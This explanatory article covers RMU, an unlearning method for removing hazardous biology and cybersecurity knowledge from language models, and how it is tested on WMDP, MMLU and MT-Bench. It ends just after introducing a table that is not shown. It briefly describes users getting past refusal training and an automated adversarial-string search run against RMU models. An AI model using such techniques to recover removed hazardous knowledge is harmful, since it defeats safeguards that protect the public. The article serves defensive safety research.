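# Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and its side effects on general model capability

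## What unlearning is meant to do, and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it can no longer use some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first pursued it for privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Researchers have since become interested in using unlearning for safety, to remove dangerous expertise from models.

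Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is an unlearning method for large language models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented it alongside a new test of hazardous knowledge. A model treated with RMU fails on expert questions in biology and cybersecurity, while its average score on general knowledge barely changes. But Li and colleagues found that treated models also lost harmless knowledge in related subjects, including introductory virology and computer security. To judge how much this loss matters, we need to know what RMU was meant to remove and what the usual tests can detect.

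### How a language model handles a question

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits a harmless question such as "What temperature suits baker's yeast growing in a laboratory flask?" into a dozen or so tokens and turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation, or a representation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models that are fairly small by current standards, and even these have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at every layer.

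Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so each token carries a running sum of the contributions of all the layers so far, called the residual stream. A layer has two components that make these additions. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and might connect "temperature" with "yeast". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately, and might add what the model has stored about yeast and warmth. Li and colleagues think a model encodes its knowledge in the MLP blocks, and RMU alters only those. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Later layers work on the sum from earlier ones, so RMU can disturb an early layer and affect every layer after it.

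### Unlearning, refusal and data filtering

Suppose a developer wanted a chatbot that could not help anyone culture yeast. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline such requests. But the model still has the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting a stronger method. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also hold that refusal alone does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

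The developer could instead remove every text about yeast from the training data, so that the model never learns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology close to weapons work, using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a second program to judge the documents it flagged. Their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers the problem in a finished model must start over, and the training runs for O'Brien and colleagues' project alone cost $476,000. A filtered model can also still use information that a user supplies, such as a page pasted in from a yeast manual. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds that filtering out a subject with both good and bad uses removes the good uses too. This is true, but it applies equally to unlearning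 that removes too much.

Unlearning alters a model that has already been trained. The strict test compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch on all the original data except the part to be removed. Training involves chance, so the two models need not be identical. Unlearning is exact if they follow the same probability distribution. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls the comparison with a retrained model the gold standard, but explains that hardly anyone can carry it out for a large language model because outsiders often have no access to the training data and retraining costs too much.

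Hazardous knowledge is also difficult to unlearn because a capability may come from records that nobody can identify. For example, no one has a list of all the web pages from which a model learned to grow yeast. Researchers therefore use two samples of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. They then question the altered model and infer from its answers whether the unlearning worked. A wrong answer does not show whether the knowledge is gone or only unusable, so *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as a candidate safeguard rather than an established one.

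### What RMU was meant to remove

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, which they colour green, yellow and red. Green is general knowledge, such as how to culture yeast, that mitochondria supply a cell with energy, or that ransomware is a type of malicious software. Yellow is expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but not part of it, such as advanced virology or the skills that precede a search for software vulnerabilities. Red is knowledge directly useful for building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid.

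The plan is to remove yellow knowledge so that the model is of little help with red activities, which require that knowledge along the way. The model should also keep as much green knowledge as possible. In practice, it should fail expert questions near weapons work but still answer ordinary questions about biology and computing.

The levels grade knowledge by how much harm it could do, but harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Viral vectors, which carry genetic material into cells, are a source of concern but also a tool of gene therapy. People who defend computer networks study the same techniques as people who attack them. Even the yeast question draws on sterile technique and growth media, which microbiologists use for many organisms. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) see such dual-use knowledge as a basic limit on what unlearning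 can do for safety. They argue that a model may combine harmless facts to harmful effect, and that removing those facts would damage legitimate uses.

Li and colleagues knew of the problem and responded to it in several ways. Their questions mainly cover offensive knowledge and avoid defensive material such as biosafety protocols. They suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and give vetted researchers the original. They also wrote questions on chemistry but did not try to make models unlearn it, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

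### WMDP: a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

RMU came with a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, and *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's short public summary, still gives that figure.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce.

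WMDP tests yellow knowledge, which precedes, is closely related to or forms a component of dangerous (red) knowledge, because a public test of red knowledge would itself be a hazard. A similar test of the ability to brew beer might cover yeast, sugar and temperature without giving a recipe. Someone who failed it badly probably could not brew, but someone who passed might still be unable to. Li and colleagues likewise take a low WMDP score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score as proof that it is dangerous.

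Their one check on the stand-in used 122 biology questions they had set aside during the writing as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is useful support, but it comes from one model, and the private questions were a by-product of the same writing process. It is better evidence about whether unlearning carries over to harder questions of the same kind than about what a person could achieve with the model's help.

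The testing software scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and it takes the most probable letter as the answer. Even a model that would produce gibberish in conversation therefore gets an answer recorded for every question. Random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. On the 1,273 biology questions, a guesser would score within about 2.5 percentage points of that 19 times out of 20. A model that always chose the same letter would also score near 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly. A chance-level score therefore shows that the model's choices carry no information about the right answers, but it doesn't show why.

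Ignorance alone might not bring a model's score down to about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Three models that saw only the answer choices, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right. The model trained with the stricter filter had seen little of the relevant material, but it still scored about 40% on the full biology set and about 35% on the 868 questions that remained after those 405 were removed. Some knowledge may have passed through the filter, so these scores are not a clean measure of ignorance. Still, they suggest that a model scoring close to 25% on the full set has lost the ability to use ordinary test-taking cues as well as knowledge of the facts.

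### MMLU and MT-Bench: stand-ins for everything else

Most unlearning studies test general knowledge with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has about 14,000 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

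MMLU is good at detecting broad damage, since a badly damaged model will score worse in many subjects at once. It is much less precise about any single subject, because some have only 100 questions, and a score of 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The subjects that matter most for RMU are the ones closest to the removed knowledge, and Li and colleagues name four: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security.

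Many of the virology questions are themselves faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 questions from each subject by hand and found errors in 57% of the virology sample, against an estimated 6.49% for the test as a whole. The official answer was wrong in about a third of the virology questions. Strong models of the time scored around 60% on the full virology sample and around 90% with the faulty questions removed, so a virology score understates what a capable model knows. A large drop after unlearning is still informative, because the questions are the same before and after, but its exact size deserves little weight.

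Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model can hold a conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests this with 80 two-part tasks, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay. Another language model grades the replies, usually from 1 to 10. SCRUB, one of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, shows why such a test is needed. It lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score moderately, from 58.1% to 51.2%, but left the model useless as a chatbot, with an MT-Bench score of 1.43, down from 7.33.

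MT-Bench is weak evidence about small or narrow losses of capability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. They also found that model judges tend to favour long answers (GPT-4 much less than the others), may favour their own, and make mistakes in grading mathematics. Scores can also change with the judge. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, whereas *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety methods, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so scores from the two may not be comparable. MT-Bench also has only ten tasks on science and engineering, so a model could forget most of microbiology without its score falling.

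### Why retention is harder to verify than forgetting

An unlearning method has to lower scores on the forget topic without lowering scores on anything else. Either goal is trivial alone, since a model that outputs random tokens meets the first and an unmodified model meets the second. Xu and colleagues divide retention into utility, meaning that the model keeps its useful abilities, and specificity, meaning that unrelated information stays as it was. If a model still writes good essays and passes law exams but can no longer answer the yeast question, it has kept most of its utility, although the unlearning was not specific.

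Forgetting is easier to test than retention because it concerns one field, and WMDP has hundreds of questions for each field it covers. Retention concerns everything else the model could do, and any test samples only a small part of that. It is also hard to know where to look for damage, because wanted and unwanted knowledge are entangled inside the model. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes the side effects of unlearning hard to predict.

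Researchers also disagree about what knowledge unlearning should preserve. Li and colleagues include MMLU's virology questions in the knowledge to keep, but O'Brien and colleagues exclude virology from their measure of harmless biology because, they say, it overlaps too much with WMDP. A model retrained without the forget set would presumably also know less virology, so some of the loss may be a result of successful unlearning. Measuring how much would require such a retrained model for comparison.

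Most studies deal with this by reporting one score for forgetting and another for retention. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% followed this design. It remains in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, measures a new method against RMU on WMDP and MMLU. Thaker and colleagues also showed that separate scores can miss large losses in capability. They took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. In the yeast question, the name of a virus would replace one of the wrong temperatures, which should make the question easier if anything. The original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher on the altered questions. After RMU, the same change lowered the model's accuracy across MMLU by 28 points, a weakness that its score on the standard questions had not revealed.

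## How RMU changes a model

RMU starts with two identical copies of a trained model. One copy stays frozen as a record of how the original processed text. Training turns the other, the updated copy, into the unlearned model. This training is meant to move all of the updated copy's activations on hazardous text close to the same arbitrary point, while keeping its activations on ordinary text matched to the frozen copy's.

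Li and colleagues train the model on plain passages of text rather than on questions and answers. They did not assume access to the WMDP questions, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge given only a limited sample of it. Training uses only the activations at a single layer, not the words that the model would produce, and the model fails on hazardous questions because of the changes to those activations.

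### The target vector and the forget loss

Before training begins, the program generates a random unit vector u, which it keeps fixed throughout training. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each position in an activation (4,096 numbers for Zephyr-7B), then rescales the vector so that its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1. Multiplying u by a chosen coefficient c gives the target vector c·u, which points the same way as u but has length c.

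The direction of u is random and has no connection with biology or computing. However, none of its entries is negative, which limits the directions it can take. Two separate draws would typically point about 41 degrees apart, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired state. RMU's loss has two parts. The forget loss, F, is the average squared distance between the target vector and the updated copy's activations on forget text:

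F = (1/n) · Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here t is a token in a passage from the forget set, n is the number of tokens in the passage, and h(t) is the updated copy's activation for that token at the chosen layer. The double bars mean the length of a vector, and Σ adds up the results for all n tokens.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, so the target vector is (3.9, 5.2). A forget-set token with the activation (1, 2) falls short of the target by 2.9 and 3.2, so its forget loss is 2.9² + 3.2² = 8.41 + 10.24 = 18.65.

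Every token in a forget passage has the same target, even "the" and "of". *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods and shows that its forget loss is exactly the squared distance from the average activation to the target plus the spread of the individual activations around that average. If a second token has the activation (3, 2), its loss is 11.05 and the average loss over the two tokens is 14.85. The average activation is (2, 2), whose squared distance to the target is 13.85. The spread contributes the remaining 1, because each token lies a distance of 1 from that average.

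Shifting both tokens by the same amount could remove the 13.85 but not the final 1. To reduce the loss to zero, training has to give both tokens the same activation, and the later layers then could not distinguish the two words from those activations. So RMU moves hazardous text to an unusual place and, to the extent that training succeeds, also erases the differences between one piece of hazardous text and another.

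### The retain loss and the weight α

The same weights process all text, so a model trained on the forget loss alone could drift towards the target vector on everything it read. The retain loss, R, guards against this. It is the average squared distance between the two copies' activations on the same retain text:

R = (1/m) · Σ ‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖²

Here s is a token in a passage from the retain set, m is the number of tokens in that passage, h(s) is the updated copy's activation and h₀(s) is the frozen copy's, both at the same layer as before. The copies are identical when training starts, so R begins at zero and grows only as harmless activations drift. Training reduces the sum of the two losses, with a weight α on the second:

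L = F + α·R

Suppose a token in a harmless sentence about baking has the activation (2, 1) in the frozen copy and has drifted to (2.1, 0.9) in the updated one. The retain loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Li and colleagues set its weight, α, to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so this small drift adds 1,200 × 0.02 = 24 to the total loss. A change to the weights that moved the hazardous activation all the way to its target but caused this drift would therefore raise the total loss from 18.65 to 24.

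This weighting makes the method selective. If activations on forget text and retain text could only move by the same amount in the same direction, the total loss would be lowest after a shift of less than 0.004, and the model would hardly change. RMU can reduce the loss substantially only through weight changes that move activations on forget text a long way and barely move those on retain text. In effect, the updated layers have to learn to distinguish the two kinds of text.

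The retain loss protects only text in the retain set and text the model processes in much the same way. A high α does little for a harmless passage that resembles the forget text more than the retain text, because the retain loss doesn't measure drift on such passages. RMU's effect on them depends on how the updated layers generalise.

### A round of training

With the losses defined, the algorithm itself is short:

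1. Take a few biology passages from the forget set and a few passages from the retain set.
2. Run the forget passages through the updated copy as far as the chosen layer, and compute F.
3. Run the retain passages through both copies as far as the same layer, and compute R.
4. Calculate how each adjustable weight affects F + α·R, and change those weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Do the same with cybersecurity passages from the forget set, then return to biology, and continue to alternate.

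Alternating between the two topics lets a single run remove knowledge of both. If the run finished one topic before starting the other, the second round of changes might undo the first.

RMU leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues compute the loss at a chosen layer ℓ and adjust only the MLP weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. They found this sufficient in practice, and it saves enough memory to make the method workable on a model with 34 billion parameters. For Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7, so they adjusted layers 5, 6 and 7, whose MLP blocks hold about 7% of the model's weights. The layers after the seventh keep their original weights but receive activations unlike any they received in training.

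RMU requires little training. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, reran it on Zephyr-7B with 500 updates of four forget passages each, alternating between biology passages cut off at 512 tokens and cybersecurity passages cut off at 768. The run used two graphics processors and 2,000 forget passages, which contained at most about 1.3 million tokens of hazardous text.

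### Choosing the settings

The choices that matter most are the layer, the coefficient c and the retain weight α. Li and colleagues settled on layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. They needed a much longer target vector for two larger models, so they set c = 300 for both. They set α to 350 for Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and to 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral in which every layer has eight alternative MLP blocks.

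These numbers are hard to compare across models because the typical length of an activation differs between models. In Zephyr-7B, a harmless drift of 0.19 adds as much to the total loss as a hazardous activation that misses its target by the full length c. The equivalent drift is 7.5 in Mixtral and 16 in Yi. Yi's harmless activations were not necessarily less protected, since a drift of 16 may be small compared with the activations themselves. But the settings don't carry over between models, so each new model needs its own search.

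The layer and the coefficient also depend on each other. Dang and colleagues held c at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from the third to the thirty-first. It worked from layer 3 to layer 10 and was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, activations on forget text start out shorter than 6.5 and grow towards that length during training. In the later layers they are already longer than 6.5, and Dang and colleagues observed that their length then stayed the same and the forget loss failed to settle. (Their own variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length from the length of the original activation.)

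However, when Dang and colleagues raised c at a fixed layer, accuracy fell further on WMDP but also fell on MMLU, and the loss of general knowledge was large at high values of c. The published settings are therefore one of a range of possible trade-offs. Li and colleagues chose them by searching for low WMDP scores with high MMLU scores, so a developer who cared about some other ability would have had reason to choose differently.

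### The text to forget and the text to keep

For biology, the forget set consists of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Li and colleagues used the papers that the question writers had drawn on for the biology part of WMDP, but did not include the questions themselves. A low score after training is good evidence that RMU works on the material in those papers, and weaker evidence that it works on hazardous biology the papers don't cover.

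The cybersecurity forget set comes from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues searched it for terms connected with offensive work, had a version of the language model Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They instructed the model to look for practical detail that a reader could act on, and to mark down licences, textbooks and lists of resources that lacked it. But some of the search terms, such as "dynamic analysis" (studying a program while it runs), describe things that defenders do every day.

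Choosing the retain set was harder. Li and colleagues first built one for each subject. For biology, they sampled PubMed papers from across general biology, excluding the forget papers and anything that matched a list of sensitive keywords. For computing, they searched GitHub for ordinary topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. These texts seem suitable because they contain the harmless knowledge most at risk from unlearning.

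Li and colleagues used neither. They found that unlearning worked better when the retain text was clearly different in kind from the forget text, and they were concerned that similar text would teach the model the unlearned material again. Similar text may cause problems because it makes the two losses conflict. A general biology paper and a forget-set paper share much of their vocabulary and many of their laboratory methods. If a phrase such as "cell culture" appears in both, the forget loss pushes its activation towards the target vector, while the retain loss, with 1,200 times the weight, keeps it near its original value. The model can satisfy both only by using the surrounding text to tell the two cases apart. Where it can't, the retain loss dominates and the model unlearns less.

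Li and colleagues instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. This resolves the conflict by removing most of the harmless biology and computing from the retain set, which leaves that knowledge with little direct protection. They acknowledged that with Wikitext the method cannot determine exactly what to remove and what to keep. They published the unused sets, hoping that later methods would make better use of them.

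An experiment by Shkabrii and colleagues supports the view that RMU works poorly when the retain set is closely related to the forget set. They taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their university subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to about chance level, but accuracy on the university subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%, and tuning the layer and other settings did not close the gap. Their own method kept accuracy on the university subjects at 97%, so it was possible to remove one fact about a person from that model and keep the other. The test is artificial, because it uses short facts about people who share at most a name with anyone in ordinary text, but it suggests that the subject-specific retain sets would not have solved the problem on their own.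 A method that moves every forget-set token to the same point has trouble removing one fact about a person without damaging another.

### From CUT to RMU

RMU is the second version of the method. Li and colleagues presented the first, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), when they launched WMDP in March 2024. CUT had the same retain loss but a more elaborate target, which was meant to make the model process hazardous text as a beginner would.

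To find the direction for this, they gave the frozen model pairs of short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some topic and one telling it that it was an expert. Subtracting the second activation from the first gave what they called an unlearning control vector, meant to represent the absence of knowledge about that topic. They made one for each of a list of topics, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system). During training, they drew one of these vectors at random for each batch of text and used this forget loss, averaged over the forget set:

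F = ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·v)‖²

Here x is a forget passage, h(x) and h₀(x) are the activations of the updated and frozen copies of the model on x, and v is the control vector. Li and colleagues argued that this vector would be more precise than a generic direction.

Their later tests did not bear this out. They found that the size of the activations mattered more than the direction in which training moved them, and so the novice and expert prompts were doing little of the work. On 23 April 2024, Li and colleagues announced that they had replaced CUT with RMU, a simpler method with similar performance. The random vector u took the place of all the control vectors. A generic direction, which they had first regarded as the cruder option, turned out to be good enough. It also changes what one should take RMU to be doing, because a model whose activations lie along a random direction is not in the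 state of a beginner, or in any other state that the training text would have produced. (Some later researchers have gone back to choosing the direction, among them those behind *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).)

Replacing CUT with RMU also changed the target for each token's activation. CUT's target was the original activation plus a shift, so two tokens' activations could differ by as much after training as before. RMU uses the same fixed target for every token, so it trains the model to eliminate the spread that Shkabrii and colleagues identified in RMU's forget loss, which CUT did not do.

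CUT's scores were close to those that RMU achieved later. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Yi-34B lost more general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 72.9% to 69.0%. Both models' scores on the chemistry questions fell by about four points, although chemistry was not a target for removal. Comparing these scores point by point with RMU's would be unreliable, because Li and colleagues revised the WMDP questions on the same day that they changed the method. They removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse.

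### The published scores

Li and colleagues presented the revised work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The table shows their results for models current that year, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
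| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Yi-34B | none | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

RMU brought all three models close to the 25% chance level on both hazardous subjects, though even the lowest score, 28.2%, is higher than guessing would normally produce. RMU removed between 79% and 89% of the models' above-chance accuracy on WMDP, and between 2% and 5% of it on MMLU. The MMLU losses are small on average, but they fell mostly on a few subjects close to the forget set.

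Dang and colleagues reproduced the Zephyr-7B result by training their own version with the published layer, c and α. Their model scored 28.8% on biology, 28.8% on cybersecurity and 56.8% on MMLU. The biology score is 2.4 points lower than the original and the other two are within a point, which is reasonable agreement for separate training runs. Anyone can also download and test the original treated model, which the Center for AI Safety released as *Zephyr RMU*.

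The three older methods did much worse. LLMU (Large Language Model Unlearning) trains a model to predict forget text badly and to give random continuations, and also trains it to keep its behaviour on normal text. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) finds the weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. LLMU and SSD both removed a larger share of the model's above-chance score on MMLU than on either part of WMDP, so they harmed general knowledge more than the knowledge they targeted. SCRUB was more selective, but it still left a biology score of 43.8% and lowered MMLU more than RMU did.

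Li and colleagues searched over a range of settings for each of these methods, so careless tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison was still somewhat uneven, because SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers and they had to adapt both to text. They also pointed out that SCRUB is known to perform poorly when most of the training examples behind the unwanted knowledge are unavailable, as they were here.

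## Why disturbed activations stop the model from answering

An RMU-trained model's failure to answer hazardous questions must arise after the layers that RMU adjusts, where unchanged weights process the disturbed activations. Researchers have attributed this failure to the size of the activations and to their similarity to one another. They also disagree about whether RMU removes the knowledge or only makes it inaccessible.

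### Oversized activations

Li and colleagues found that lengthening the activations on hazardous text in early layers made it difficult for later layers to process them. In Yi-34B, where they set the target vector at layer 15, the average activation length rose sharply on the forget set after about 200 updates but stayed close to the original model's on general biology papers and ordinary code.

Those harmless texts came from the subject-specific retain sets, which Li and colleagues had left out of training. So RMU left the model's activations on most related text undisturbed, even though the model had not been trained on that text. But averages over long passages can hide a disturbance at a few specialised words, and an activation can change direction while keeping the same length.

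Li and colleagues report the effect of length without deriving it. A likely reason is that each block in these models rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. Suppose the useful content of an activation has length 1, and training adds an unrelated vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. The sum has length of about 6.6, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.15. Later blocks still receive that content, but they were trained on it at full strength.

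Later experiments support the view that the size of the change to the activations matters more than its direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of RMU whose target is the original activation plus a large fixed vector, much as in CUT. With a random vector, Zephyr-7B's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. With a vector that represents truthfulness inside the model, it fell to 28.2%, though the choice of vector did change other behaviour. Training the model instead to remove the part of its activations along a random direction only lowered the score to 50.2%.

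They also tried drawing a new random vector at every training step. The score then stayed at 53.1%, because successive updates pushed in unrelated directions and undid one another. RMU normally picks its vector at random once, and the treated model adds much the same vector each time, although Huu-Tien and colleagues describe this as flooding the residual stream with random noise.

Adding a fixed vector gave a cosine similarity of 0.11 between the new and original activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the added vector was at right angles to the original activation, it must have been about nine times as long.

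### The theory of Dang and colleagues

Dang and colleagues start from the fact that RMU has a single target for all hazardous text. They assume that training succeeds, so that every token t in a forget passage ends up at the target apart from a small random error ε:

h(t) = c·u + ε

Let g stand for all the layers after the changed one, and W for the final step that turns an activation into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Because ε is small, its effect on the logits is roughly linear:

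logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

J is the matrix that describes how g's output responds to small changes in its input near c·u. The first term is the same for every hazardous passage, and the second is random error that the later layers may magnify or shrink. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits are partly random, so the model has low confidence in its next token and produces wrong or meaningless text.

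Shkabrii and colleagues also point out that the later layers must respond alike to all inputs whose activations reach the target. This accounts well for the WMDP scores. If every hazardous question produces much the same activations, the letters A to D receive much the same logits each time, and the model's choice doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It would also explain why treated models score lower than models that never learned the material. An untrained model can still use cues such as picking the longest answer, but RMU also disturbs the activations on the answer choices, which would make those cues harder to use.

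The derivation supports the claim that the model gives similar outputs for different inputs better than the claim that it has low confidence. The fixed term W·g(c·u) might give one token a very high score, and the model would then repeat that token with high confidence. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But the program draws u only once, so c·u does not vary within a given model. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

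They therefore measured confidence directly. The original Zephyr-7B and an RMU version each generated 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, always taking the token with the highest logit. These highest logits were generally lower and more tightly bunched in the RMU version. The bunching is consistent with the idea that the later layers now receive similar activations for all hazardous text. The lower values are consistent with low confidence, but less conclusively, because a token's probability depends on the gaps between logits rather than on their level.

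The similarity of the activations may also explain why an automated search by Li and colleagues failed against RMU. The search looked for strings of text that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous prompts. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This kind of search relies on measuring how small changes to the prompt affect the output. Dang and colleagues argue that it gets almost no signal from a model whose activations stay near c·u regardless of the prompt's wording.

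Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, offer an argument that does not depend on sameness. Let z be an activation, and let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on the correct continuation, which is higher when the model finds that continuation less probable. Adding a small random vector v changes the average loss to:

E[ℓ(z + v)] ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2)·Tr(H)

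Here μ is the variance of each entry of v, and Tr(H) adds up the curvature of the loss along every dimension. Pushes that raise the loss cancel those that lower it on average, leaving only the effect of curvature. Under the assumption that the loss curves upwards around z, a random push makes the prediction worse on average. However, the derivation requires v to be small and to average zero, whereas RMU's target vector is longer than the activations it replaces and has no negative entries. The argument gives a reason to expect harm but no estimate of its size.

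The variant in *Beyond Forgetting* helps to separate the effects of size and sameness. Its target keeps the differences between tokens, so training does not push their activations towards a single point, yet accuracy fell to about chance. Accuracy also came close to chance with CUT, which preserved those differences too. A large enough added vector therefore seems sufficient to stop the later layers from producing the answer, though sameness may make the failure more complete.

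### Why c must exceed the length of the activation

A simple calculation suggests that RMU with c fixed at 6.5 failed in Zephyr-7B's later layers because the activations there were already longer than the target vector.

Suppose training only adds the target vector cu, where c = 6.5, to an activation of length r at right angles to it. The loss, which is the squared distance to the target, then falls from r² + c² to r². If r is 2, the loss falls by 91%, from 46.25 to 4, and the new activation points nearly along u, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. If r is 20, the loss falls by only 10%, from 442.25 to 400, and the cosine similarity is 0.31.

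Lowering the loss further would require the three layers to cancel the original activation, which differs for every token. This is much harder to learn than adding one vector to every hazardous input. In the later layers, adding that vector therefore has little effect, and the original content still dominates.

Dang and colleagues' measurements of direction are consistent with this. They applied RMU at layer 7 with c set to 1, 2, 5 and 10, and measured the cosine similarity between u and the activations on the forget sets. Similarity increased with c, and at c = 5 and c = 10 the values peaked near 1.

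They also tried to derive the link between c and alignment. They replaced the later layers with a linear approximation J, wrote a for the average original activation on forget text (less the small error), and found the value of c that minimises the change downstream:

c = (‖J·a‖ / ‖J·u‖) · cos(J·u, J·a)

Dang and colleagues read this as showing that c and alignment rise together. But the developer fixes c before training, and the formula gives the value of c at which replacing a with c·u would disturb the later layers least, which is not the aim of unlearning. They accept that the derivation does not identify the best c for a given layer. The measured alignment is stronger evidence that the two rise together.

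Another of their experiments suggests that deeper layers need a larger disturbance. They added a fixed noise vector to the average activation on forget text and measured the relative change in each later layer's output. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B before unlearning, the relative change was smaller in deeper layers.

### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU, the variant that Dang and colleagues proposed, sets the length of the target separately for each forget passage:

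target = β · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u

Here h₀(x) is the frozen copy's activation on passage x, and β is a number the developer chooses. The paper reports results for β = 5, after trials with 2, 3, 5 and 10. With β = 5 the target is always five times as long as the original activation, so in the calculation above, adding the target vector would remove 96% of the forget loss at any layer. The developer no longer has to search for a new c at every layer but still has to find β by trial.

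For Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered scores most where a fixed c had been too small. Averaged over layers 3 to 10, its scores were 13.1 points below RMU's on the biology questions and 3.6 points below on the cybersecurity ones. Over layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points. At layer 7, where RMU already worked well, Adaptive RMU scored 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, while RMU scored 28.8% on both. Adaptive RMU's MMLU score was 55.0%, 1.8 points lower than RMU's.

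Dang and colleagues also applied Adaptive RMU to three other models, one layer at a time. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

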